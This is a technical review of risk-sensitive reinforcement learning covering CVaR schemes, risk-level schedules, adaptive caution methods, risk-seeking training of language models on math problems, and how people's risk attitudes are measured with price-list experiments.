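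The static walker shows the opposite of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks after winning. The last row shows that a researcher could easily mistake caution for impatience. With a 5 per cent danger at each step, a nested agent at α = 0.1 halves the reward's value for every step of delay. The fixed agent's pattern resembles hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of people who abandon their own plans.

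The number of stages also matters. Gagne and Dayan consider bets that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and lose 1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, a single bet is worth −1 under every scheme. Four in a row are worth about 0.88 under static CVaR, because several losses together are rare, but −4 under nested CVaR. Gagne and Dayan suggest that people's extreme caution might sometimes come from viewing a problem as a long series of separate risks, in which case encouraging a broader view should reduce it.

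These results come from simulations, and the human evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish between the schemes. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed 792 people's choices in the two-step task, a standard psychology experiment. On each of 200 trials, a person picks one of two options, each of which leads to one of two further states with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The person then chooses again and either wins or doesn't, with odds that drift over time. Their model learns an average and a degree of uncertainty for each option and applies CVaR with a separate α for each person.

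Allowing α to fall below 1 improved the average fit slightly. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, fell from 371.5 to 368.8 (lower is better). The cautious model fitted 40.2 per cent of people better, and many of them had an α below 0.2. When the researchers simulated choices with known settings and refitted the model, the recovered α had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the original, so individual estimates are only moderately reliable.

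For the risk-averse people, adding α to the model raised the estimated learning rate and reduced the apparent tendency to repeat earlier choices. If the model leaves out risk, someone who sticks with a familiar option because the alternative is uncertain can look like a slow learner or someone who repeats choices out of habit. But this α mixes dislike of chance with dislike of not knowing the odds, because the model's uncertainty is about the probability of winning. The fit used the fixed scheme, and static and nested CVaR gave equivalent results, so a low α from this task doesn't show what the same person would do after a slip towards the lava.

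### Stating α and carrying it elsewhere

A designer should therefore state where α applies as well as its value. "Static CVaR at 0.1 on the return of one trip" is a usable specification, but one for nested CVaR must also give the length of a step. If the model represents the bridge as one event with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, the crash gets a weight of 10 per cent. If it represents the two brake failures separately, the weight is 100 per cent. Finer steps can also lower the weight. A single 10 per cent danger counts as certain at α = 0.1, but as about 67 per cent if the model spreads it evenly over ten steps. An engineer who makes a nested agent act more often may change how cautious it is without changing α.

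The same problem arises when inferring α from behaviour. Suppose a person would pay up to 65 to avoid the highway, where a crash costs 100. A researcher who assumes nested CVaR infers an α of 0.1, and one who assumes static CVaR infers 0.147. Both models fit this answer perfectly, but the nested one predicts that the person would pay up to 100 to avoid the bridge, and the static one predicts about 7. A static agent given the nested estimate of 0.1 would pay up to 96 to avoid the highway, nearly 50% more than the person it was supposed to imitate.

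## Should the risk level change as training proceeds?

A designer who has chosen static CVaR at 0.1 for a delivery robot doesn't have to train it at 0.1 from the start. The robot could begin at α = 1 and become more cautious as it learns. If training ends at 0.1 and the designer judges the finished robot at 0.1, the objective stays the same and the schedule affects only how the robot is trained. But if the company starts carrying glass and permanently lowers α from 0.4 to 0.1, the objective has changed, and the robot's old policy may no longer be the best one.

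The only reason to use a schedule that ends at the chosen target is that learning can get stuck before it finds the best policy. Agents that are very cautious from the start get stuck easily.

### Why early caution can fail

Policy gradient methods run a batch of episodes and then adjust the agent's network to make actions from good episodes more likely and actions from bad episodes less likely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) explains that the standard CVaR version uses only the worst αN of the N episodes in a batch. It weights each one by R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the batch's α-quantile. None of these returns is above q, so every weight is negative or zero. The agent therefore learns which actions to avoid but gets no examples of actions to repeat, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

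In their Guarded Maze, an agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and takes an average of 32 points when present. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose on the extra steps of the long route, so the short route has the better average. At α = 0.05 the long route is better, because the worst 5 per cent of trips on the short route are the quarter of guard encounters with the largest losses. Losses to the guard follow an exponential distribution, so they average about 76 points in that quarter.

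The standard method learned from the worst 20 of the 400 episodes in each batch. At first, about 10 per cent of episodes reached the target by the long route. This share rose to as much as 50 per cent around the fifteenth batch, as the agent learned to avoid the guard, but none of these successes was ever among the worst 20. After about ten batches, the worst 20 were mostly episodes in which the agent met no guard and never reached the target. These all scored exactly −32, so each had a weight of zero, and learning stopped.

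Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape is very unlikely once this happens. If a fraction p of episodes share the lowest return and p is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n batches is at most

n × exp(−2N(p − α)²)

With N = 400, α = 0.05 and p = 0.25, this probability is less than one in ten million, even over a million batches. To escape, the agent would need a batch with fewer than 20 failures when the expected number is 100. The proof depends on all failures having exactly the same score. If their scores differed slightly, the agent would continue to learn, but still only from failures.

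### Starting neutral and becoming cautious

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), starts at α = 1, where it uses every episode, and lowers the risk level in a straight line. In batch m of M, the level is

α_m = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(ρM))

where α is the target and ρ is the share of training spent getting there. Greenberg and colleagues set ρ to 0.8, so the last fifth of training takes place at the target.

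Suppose the target is 0.1 and training consists of 100 batches of 400 episodes. The last column shows which option has the higher CVaR in the earlier choice between a sure 10 and the gamble on 20 or −40.

| Batch | Risk level | Episodes used | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 400 | gamble |
| 20 | 0.775 | 310 | gamble |
| 40 | 0.55 | 220 | sure 10 |
| 60 | 0.325 | 130 | sure 10 |
| 80 to 100 | 0.1 | 40 | sure 10 |

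Over the whole of training, the schedule uses about 18,200 of the 40,000 episodes, while training at 0.1 throughout would use 4,000.

However, a schedule can also cause an agent to get stuck. The gamble is the better option for the first 35 batches, so suppose that by then the agent takes it 99 per cent of the time. From batch 36 the sure 10 is better, but the agent doesn't switch. As long as the worst fraction α of its outcomes includes some wins, the CVaR of gambling with probability p is

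(20α − 10 + 4p)/α

This rises with p, so each small adjustment makes the agent gamble more, even though always taking the sure 10 would be better. The gamble wins nine times out of ten, so taking the sure 10 slightly more often mostly replaces wins. The agent starts to change only when α falls below 1 − 0.9p = 0.109, because the worst fraction then no longer includes any wins. The schedule reaches this level in batch 80.

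A schedule can make the result worse. If the target were 0.25, an agent trained on the schedule would never give up the gamble and would finish with a CVaR of about −4. An agent trained at 0.25 from the start, choosing each option half the time at first, would learn to take the sure 10 and finish with a CVaR of 10.

Greenberg and colleagues saw a similar result in the maze when they used the schedule alone. The agent learned the short route, and it had stopped trying the long route by the time α was low enough to favour it. Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral agent had the same drawback.

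### Adding harder episodes

CeSoR therefore combines the schedule with a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common during training. With the default settings, each batch goes through four steps:

1. Draw the conditions for 80 of the 400 episodes from their true distribution, and the conditions for the other 320 from an adjusted distribution.
2. Run the episodes and set a cut-off. This is either the α-quantile of returns under the true conditions or the 20 per cent quantile under the adjusted ones, whichever is higher.
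3. Refit the adjusted distribution to the conditions in episodes at or below the cut-off. In the maze, this gives new values for the guard's probability and average payment.
4. Update the policy using the worst fraction α_m, weighting each episode by how likely its conditions are in reality compared with the adjusted distribution.

The 80 ordinary episodes keep exposing the agent to the full range of conditions, because which conditions are most dangerous may change as it learns.

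Greenberg and colleagues say the sampler keeps the agent cautious while α is still high. But exact weights in step 4 would, on average, cancel the effect of sampling difficult episodes more often. Part of the caution may come from the limits of 1/5 and 5 that Greenberg and colleagues place on the weights for numerical stability. Suppose the sampler raises the probability of a guard from 20 to 90 per cent. The exact weights are then 0.22 for episodes with a guard and 8 for episodes without one. Cutting the 8 to 5 gives episodes with a guard 29 per cent of the total weight instead of 20.

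Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on two other tasks. In one, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, and the leader brakes hard at least once in about 4 per cent of episodes. In the other, an agent decides how many computer servers to run, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 one-hour episodes.

| Task | Target α | Risk-neutral training | Standard CVaR training | CeSoR |
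|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | 0.05 | Takes the short route | Usually misses the target | Takes the long route |
| Driving | 0.01 | Has rare crashes | Falls too far behind | Keeps a safe distance |
| Servers | 0.01 | Runs 4 by default | Always runs 8 | Runs 5 and adds more at peaks |

In the driving task, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent compared with the other two methods. Standard CVaR training did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR, the measure it was supposed to optimise. The schedule and the sampler were both necessary. In the maze, the sampler alone got stuck, as the standard method did. In the driving task, using only the schedule or only the sampler gave a worse mean and CVaR than using both.

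The main results show how returns vary between test episodes, not between repeated training runs, so they don't measure how reliably CeSoR finds these policies. CeSoR also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier in a simulator than on a real road. Greenberg and colleagues describe the straight-line schedule as a heuristic.

### Starting bold

An agent can also start out risk-seeking. In *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and Yun (2022) trained teams of agents this way in the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. The agents learn a distribution of returns for each action. At first, they judge each action by the best quarter of its distribution, which favours actions that might turn out very well. The range then widens until it covers the whole distribution,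 which makes the agents risk-neutral. If the final policy should be cautious, the range narrows again to the worst quarter (α = 0.25).

Oh and colleagues tried schedules of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps out of 8 million, so even the longest took up less than 1 per cent of training. The table shows the share of battles won at the end, with five runs per setting.

| Map | Neutral throughout | Bold, then neutral | Averse throughout | Bold, then averse |
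|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 95% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 3s5z | 82% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| 5m vs 6m | 61% | 72% | 70% | 79% |
| 3s vs 5z | 42% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Corridor | 53% | 66% | 12% | 32% |
| 6h vs 8z | 24% | 34% | 8% | 12% |
| MMM2 | 4% | 52% | 0% | 61% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% |

Most of the differences favour the schedule, and the largest is on MMM2, one of the hardest maps. Such a large effect from so short a phase is surprising. Perhaps early luck decides whether a team ever discovers a winning tactic on a hard map, in which case five runs are too few to measure the effect well. Searching over three schedule lengths may also have given the scheduled agents an advantage, since the fixed-level agents had no equivalent setting to tune.

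The final risk level still mattered. On 3s vs 5z, where a team has to alternate between retreating and shooting, the risk-averse agents won no battles with or without the schedule. Agents that stayed risk-seeking throughout training failed on every map. Oh and colleagues report a comparison of schedule lengths for only one map, 3s5z, where longer schedules did worse. They attribute this to the agents continuing to explore when they should have been settling on a policy.

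### Risk-seeking language models

Language models start reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from earlier training, and these can also trap them. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to solve mathematics problems. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is. Ordinary training often raises pass@1 while making the answers so similar that pass@k stalls or falls.

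Their method, RS-GRPO, modifies GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and compares each reward with the average. RS-GRPO replaces the average reward for each problem with its entropic risk at a negative β, which is risk-seeking. (Jiang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their β = 2 is −2 here.) An answer with reward r then gets the learning weight

−(1/β) × (exp(−βr)/A − 1)

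where A is the average of exp(−βr) over the sampled answers.

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a hard problem and only one is correct. The correct answer has a weight of 0.94 under ordinary training and 2.14 at β = −2. For an easy problem with 15 correct answers, the one wrong answer has a weight of −0.94 under ordinary training and −0.43 at β = −2. If we measure each problem's influence on learning by adding up the absolute values of its 16 weights, the two problems have equal influence under ordinary training, but the hard one has five times as much at β = −2.

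Risk-seeking training can help a model move away from an action it already favours. In a small experiment, an agent chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards and started out strongly favouring one that paid 0.6, although another paid 1. The agent stayed with the 0.6 action under risk-neutral and mildly risk-seeking training, but found the better action when β was −4 or lower. Very strong risk-seeking slowed learning, which agrees with a result that Jiang and colleagues prove.

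On real problems, they used β = −2 for the main comparison. The table gives average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
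| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The gain in pass@32 is fairly consistent, though with the 7-billion-parameter model, two rival methods that train for pass@k directly scored higher on pass@32 but lower on pass@1. RS-GRPO also made the model less reliable on some easy problems. On five of the benchmarks, 8 per cent of problems that the GRPO model never solved were sometimes solved with RS-GRPO, while 3 per cent went from sometimes solved to never solved. Another 3 per cent went from always correct to usually correct, and 1 per cent went from usually correct to always correct.

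Jiang and colleagues found that varying the strength of risk-seeking gave no better pass@1 than keeping β at −2 throughout. They tried lowering it gradually, switching to ordinary training partway through, and making it stronger for harder problems. Starting risk-seeking and finishing risk-neutral seems natural because pass@1 is the average reward. However, they don't give figures for these attempts or report how they affected pass@k, so this is weak evidence against schedules in general.

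A plausible reason for the result is that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the entropic risk for a problem rises whenever the model's accuracy on it rises, at every β. A model able to solve every problem would therefore have the same best policy at every β. The parameter mainly determines which problems training emphasises most, so even a fixed β affects the course of training more than the policy it aims for. In the maze, by contrast, α = 1 and α = 0.05 favour different routes, so an agent that never reached its target risk level would learn the wrong one.

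### When the target itself moves

Sometimes the designer wants a different final policy. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, give the example of an investor who becomes more conservative in a downturn. They analyse a learner that makes a decision in each of T rounds and tries to keep the CVaR of a random cost low, where each round t has its own risk level α_t. The learner's dynamic regret is the total amount by which its CVaR cost exceeds that of the best decision in each round.

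Wang and colleagues measure change in the risk level by adding up all its movements:

V_α = |α₂ − α₁| + |α₃ − α₂| + … + |α_T − α_{T−1}|

A similar sum, V_f, measures drift in the costs. If the learner can observe gradients and has enough samples, its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) × (V_α + V_f)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero if V_α + V_f grows more slowly than T.

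For a level that only falls, V_α is just the difference between its start and its end. Moving from 1 to 0.1 gives 0.9 whether it takes ten rounds or ten thousand. Going back and forth costs more. One switch between 0.1 and 0.8 gives 0.7 and seven switches give 4.9, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.9 if the costs don't drift. In simulations of a car park that adjusts its prices, regret also rose with the number of switches. (Wang and colleagues describe a move from 0.5 to 0.8 in one simulation as more conservative, but under the CVaR formula in their analysis a higher α is less cautious.)

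The bound also has a hidden constant that grows as 1/α², where α is the lowest level used. The same step in α can change the objective more when α is low, because CVaR at two levels can differ by up to |1/α₁ − 1/α₂| times the largest possible cost. For the example gamble, lowering α from 1 to 0.9 reduces the CVaR by 0.67, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by 10. Lowering α linearly therefore changes the objective slowly at first and very quickly near the end. Raising 1/α linearly would spread the change more evenly for this gamble, but halfway through a schedule from α = 1 to α = 0.1, α would already be 0.18 and the agent would use only 73 of 400 episodes.

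Wang and colleagues point out that the same decision is best at every risk level α if the random part of the cost doesn't depend on the decision.

Their theory assumes that costs are convex, which rules out the traps that make schedules useful. When costs are not convex, changing the target can leave an agent stuck with its old policy. An agent trained at α = 0.8 that almost always takes the gamble would keep taking it if its owner lowered α to 0.25 and continued training. A designer who wants a trained agent to be more cautious should therefore check that it still tries the safer options, and may need to retrain it from the beginning.

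## Can an agent set its own caution from what it does not know?

A schedule gives every state the same α at a given stage of training, however often the agent has visited it. But a delivery robot may need one risk level on a street it drives every day and another on an unfamiliar street. Several methods therefore derive the risk level from the agent's experience, making the agent more cautious where it has little data and less cautious as data accumulate.

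### Caution about chance and caution about ignorance

Whether caution should fade depends on the kind of uncertainty. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble on 20 or −40, the agent might have to estimate the probability of loss. If it has lost exactly a tenth of N trials, it estimates the gamble's mean as 14, with a standard error of 18/√N. An agent applying CVaR with α = 0.1 can average either the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes (aleatoric caution) or the worst tenth of the plausible values of the mean (epistemic caution). If the error is normally distributed, the epistemic average is 14 − 1.755 × 18/√N.

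| Trials so far | Value under aleatoric caution | Value under epistemic caution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −40 | 6.9 |
| 100 | −40 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | −40 | 13.0 |
| 10,000 | −40 | 13.7 |

The epistemic agent prefers the sure 10 until it has seen about 62 trials, then prefers the gamble. The aleatoric agent never takes the gamble, because one gamble in ten loses 40 however well the agent knows the odds. Caution that fades with experience therefore suits someone who worries that the estimate is wrong, but not someone who can't tolerate the loss.

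### Measuring novelty

Schubert and colleagues proposed Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), which sets α afresh at every step according to how unfamiliar the current state is. It measures this with random network distillation, a technique that researchers had previously used to encourage exploration:

1. Create a "target" network f with random weights and never change it.
2. Train a second network, g, to reproduce the target's output in the states the agent visits.
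3. In state s, compute the error u = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖² and divide it by its running average.
4. Set α = e^(−u) and apply CVaR at that level to the predicted returns.

The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves. The second network learns to match them only for states like those it has seen, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. An error of 0.1 gives α = 0.90, an error of 1 gives 0.37 and an error of 3 gives 0.05. The agent accepts the example gamble as long as u is below 0.51.

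The earlier results for fixed risk levels on the simulated robots Ant and Hopper come from Schubert and colleagues' test of ARA. On Ant, ARA's final return was at least 14 per cent higher than that of the risk-neutral agent or any agent with a fixed risk level. On Hopper, it only matched the best fixed level, though it learned three times as fast as the risk-neutral agent. Friction and body mass already varied during training, so the 14 per cent gain reflects how well the agents coped with a familiar range of variation, not how they would cope outside it.

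The large reduction in failures comes from another task, in which a two-legged robot crosses changing terrain and loses 100 points if it falls. ARA eventually fell about a quarter as often as the neutral agent and a seventh as often as the fixed cautious agent that fell most, which means that this cautious agent fell more often than the neutral one. The agents fixed at α = 0.5 and 0.75 still had higher average returns than ARA. Since each fall loses so many points, ARA probably covered less ground. On an easier walking task, ARA earned about 23 per cent more than an agent fixed at 0.25, but the neutral agent earned the most.

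The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. Schubert and colleagues argue that an agent learns to avoid states where it fails, so these states stay rare in its data and keep a high error. But repainting a corridor could also raise u for a robot with a camera, without making the corridor more dangerous. A real danger may leave u unchanged, because the error depends only on the state. In the windy grid that Schubert and colleagues used to criticise fixed risk levels, a familiar square beside the lava would look just as familiar after the wind turned. Even a correct warning has no effect if the predicted returns leave out the danger, a limitation that applies to any use of CVaR.

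This kind of caution can also perpetuate itself, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar states never learns about them. When Schubert and colleagues trained ARA on Ant without varying the conditions, the worst runs had the more cautious settings. They suggest combining ARA with existing exploration methods.

### Trying levels and keeping what works

An agent can also pick its level by results. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks to predict the return distribution and use the gap between them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their method, TOP, values an action at

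average prediction + b × disagreement

The agent is pessimistic when b = −1. Moskovitz and colleagues count b = 0 as optimistic because learned values tend to be too high. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm (a method for repeatedly choosing among options of unknown worth) picks one of the two settings. After the episode, it changes that setting's weight in proportion to (R_m − R_{m−1})/p, where R_m is the return of episode m and p is the probability with which it picked the setting.

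In ten runs per task, optimism did better on the simulated HalfCheetah and pessimism on Hopper, and TOP matched the better setting on both. On Ant, TOP scored 6,336, against 4,242 for the standard algorithm it builds on. Part of that gain came from predicting distributions, which alone raised the score to 5,642. On six tasks where the agent sees only images, TOP had the best score on only one after 100,000 steps, but on five after 500,000.

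During training, the bandit shifted toward optimism on Humanoid and toward pessimism on Hopper. On Ant, it shifted toward pessimism until about halfway through, then back toward optimism. So the level of caution that helps an agent learn doesn't always fall as data accumulate.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports that the bandit failed to find the moderate pessimism that helped on Walker and Ant. It also points out that the bandit gets feedback only once per episode, which limits how many settings it can compare. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the settings in advance. A more basic safety problem is that the feedback is the change in return. If a bold setting earns slightly more in 999 episodes and causes a disaster in the thousandth, the bandit will favour it almost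 always.

### Looking for a stable estimate

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, replace the short list of settings with a range of α from 0.1 to 1, and update the level at every step. They train an ensemble of 10 to 32 networks from different random starting points. The spread of the networks' estimates for an action, X_t, represents the epistemic uncertainty about it at step t. For each candidate level, they compute how much the risk-adjusted estimate has just changed:

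l_t(α) = |CVaR_α(X_t) − CVaR_α(X_{t+1})|

The next α is the one with the smallest total change so far, after a random adjustment. Wu and colleagues prove that over T steps the expected total exceeds that of the best fixed α by an amount that grows no faster than √T.

Suppose five networks estimate an action's expected cost at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16, and an update changes these to 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean stays at 10 while the highest estimate falls by 4, which favours α = 1. If the update instead gives 0, 1, 2, 6 and 16, the mean halves while the highest estimate stays the same, which favours α = 0.2 even though most of the estimates have fallen. The rule therefore selects the level with the most stable estimates, regardless of how much the user minds a loss.

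In a simulated navigation task, a small drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Wu and colleagues ran 500 tests at each of three obstacle densities. They included ART, an earlier bandit method that its designers had tested on this task. Each cell gives the percentage of flights that reached the target, then the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Method | Few obstacles | More obstacles | Most obstacles |
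|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 1 | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
| ART | 84 / 9 | 73 / 15 | 54 / 25 |
| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |
| DRL-ORA with a quantile | 94 / 6 | 75 / 16 | 52 / 23 |

DRL-ORA with CVaR reached the target slightly more often than TOP, but chance could explain the differences. It also collided more often, and at the two lower densities that difference was more than four standard errors. TOP did better here for an owner who cares mainly about avoiding crashes.

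Wu and colleagues also report higher scores than ART and TOP on the balancing task CartPole, three Atari games and a packing problem. They used three training runs per method for the Atari games and report p-values below 0.001. Their rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1 with only three runs per method, so they must have counted results from the same run as separate evidence. The advantage may be real, but three runs are weak support for it.

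### A fixed level with a shrinking penalty

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, leave α alone and let the data do the adapting. Their agent keeps a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible model of the world in light of the data so far. It applies CVaR to the expected return across these models, at every step, just as the epistemic agent did for a single gamble. (They use the opposite convention, so their 0.9 is α = 0.1 here.) They prove that with N data points the average penalty for uncertainty is proportional to

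φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (α√N)

where φ and Φ are the normal density and distribution function. Four times as much data halves the penalty at any α.

The proof assumes that the agent keeps collecting data on the actions, which a cautious agent may not do. After 20 trials, the epistemic agent in the first table values the gamble at 6.9. If it always takes the sure 10 from then on, it never reaches the 62 trials it needs to switch to the gamble. Wang and Zhou's algorithm reduces this problem by drawing 1/α models at random from the posterior and valuing each action by the worst of them. With α = 0.1, all ten sampled models would value the gamble above 10 about 17 per cent of the time, so the agent would still try it occasionally. With α = 0.01, all hundred models would have to do so, and the chance of that is practically zero.

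The right α still depends on the task. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a small icy grid with holes. A player who falls into a hole escapes with some probability at each attempt. Wang and Zhou compared α levels of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 by their total shortfall from the best policy.

| Chance of escape per attempt | Best α of the four |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |

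A designer who doesn't know how hard it is to escape from a hole can't use this table to choose the best level. The best level also depends on how long the agent learns. In a separate test with ten options, α = 0.1 had the smallest shortfall after about 50,000 rounds and the largest after 200,000.

### What the designer still chooses

Schubert and colleagues present ARA as a way to spare users from choosing a risk level. But the formula e^(−u) is itself a choice, and they also tested two others.

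| Novelty u | α = e^(−u) | α = 1 − u | α = 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1 | −3 |

At u = 0.5, the first and third formulas accept the example gamble and the second refuses it. All three performed about equally well on Hopper, but on Ant with varying conditions the two alternatives to the exponential formula hardly improved after 200,000 steps. Schubert and colleagues attribute the exponential formula's advantage to its sensitivity to small errors. That can't explain its advantage over 1 − u, which is at least as cautious at every u. The alternatives may have failed because they give impossible risk levels when u exceeds 1. If u is divided by a running average that covers only recent states, a typical state keeps an α near 0.37 however much the agent has learned.

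It is even unsettled whether greater uncertainty should make an agent more cautious or less. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which trains an agent to run an electricity network, adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty during training, so the agent seeks out what ARA would avoid. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts with a low quantile of the posterior and raises it later, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. Late in training, this agent would favour a rarely tried action that ARA might still be cautious about. Boldness makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, and caution makes sense on a real road, but an agent can't tell from its uncertainty which of the two it is in.

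Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, criticise existing methods for relying on hand-tuned settings or sensor signals to adjust the risk level. Their agent trains with many weightings of the quantiles and then plans for the worst-case distribution of preferences. This reduces tuning, but the result still depends on which preferences the designer allows.

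The most serious problem is that an agent that sets its caution this way does not keep an aversion to rare harm once it knows the odds. Suppose a robot has driven a route thousands of times and knows that each trip has a 1 per cent chance of destroying its cargo. ARA's error is close to zero and α is close to 1, so the robot treats the danger as a risk-neutral agent would. Wang and Zhou's agent also approaches risk neutrality as its data grow. Yet the owner may still be as unwilling to lose the cargo as on the first day.

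One reply is that these methods were never meant to represent such an aversion. Song and colleagues state that they address risk from limited data, which they distinguish from danger in the environment itself. Another reply is to handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Wu and colleagues include a separate setting for chance, although they keep it neutral in all their experiments. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the worst predicted returns.

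With ARA, a designer could set α = α₀e^(−u), where α₀ is the owner's level, so that the robot never becomes less cautious than its owner. A Bayesian agent could use two levels, such as α = 0.5 for chance and α = 0.1 for ignorance. After N trials, it would value the example gamble at about 8 − 63/√N, so it would never choose the gamble over a sure 10 but would choose it over a sure 5 after about 440 trials. More data shrinks the second term, but the 8 depends on the level for chance, which has to come from the owner.

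## How well do simple choices measure a person's attitude to risk?

An owner rarely knows their own α, so somebody has to measure it. The cleanest method is to offer the owner gambles with stated prizes and odds, because then nobody has to guess what the owner wanted or believed. Researchers have also asked people how they feel about risk, or looked at what they do in daily life. These methods mostly disagree, so a machine can't just use whichever is most convenient.

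### From a switching row to a number

The best-known test is a list of ten choices that Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave to students and staff at three American universities. Economists call this format a multiple price list. Each row offers a choice between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each option has a 10 per cent chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rises by ten percentage points a row, until the last row offers a certain $2.00 against a certain $3.85. After participants had made their choices, the experimenters picked one row at random and played it for money.

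A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four rows, where it has the higher mean, and B in the rest. Suppose someone picks A six times before switching, and their utility has the form

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r = 0 is risk-neutral and a larger r is more averse. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff. In row six, A then scores 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 and B scores 1.30. In row seven, A scores 1.37 and B scores 1.47, so r = 0.5 fits the answers. To find every r that fits, we look for the values at which the options tie. They tie at r = 0.41 in row six and at r = 0.68 in row seven, and any r in between gives six safe choices.

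The same answers give an interval for α. If the lower prize has probability q and α is above q, A has a CVaR of 2.00 − 0.4q/α and B has a CVaR of 3.85 − 3.75q/α. These are equal when α = 1.81q, which is 0.72 in row six and 0.54 in row seven. The last three columns of the table show how many participants gave each answer.

| Safe choices | r | α | Low stakes, real | 20 times higher, hypothetical | 20 times higher, real |
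|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | none (risk-seeking) | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | above 0.91 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.72 to 0.91 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | below 0.18 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

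The earlier gamble on 20 or −40 becomes better than a sure 10 at α = 0.6, so even ten careful answers don't show which of the two the person who made six safe choices would take. Real answers can also be inconsistent. On the first low-stakes list, 28 of 212 participants switched back from B to A at least once.

### Higher stakes and real money

In Holt and Laury's experiment with real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at low stakes to 6.0 when every prize was 20 times as large, and to 7.2 when every prize was 90 times as large. Only 18 people faced the 90-times list, where B paid $346.50 or $9. Multiplying every prize by the same number would not change the choices of someone with a fixed r or a fixed α.

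Entropic risk has the opposite problem. A β of 0.2 per dollar correctly predicts about five safe choices at low stakes, but it predicts nine at 20 times the stakes, a small-scale version of Rabin's result. Holt and Laury fitted all the stakes fairly well only with a utility function that has two parameters:

U(x) = (1 − exp(−a x^(1−r))) / a, with r = 0.27 and a = 0.029

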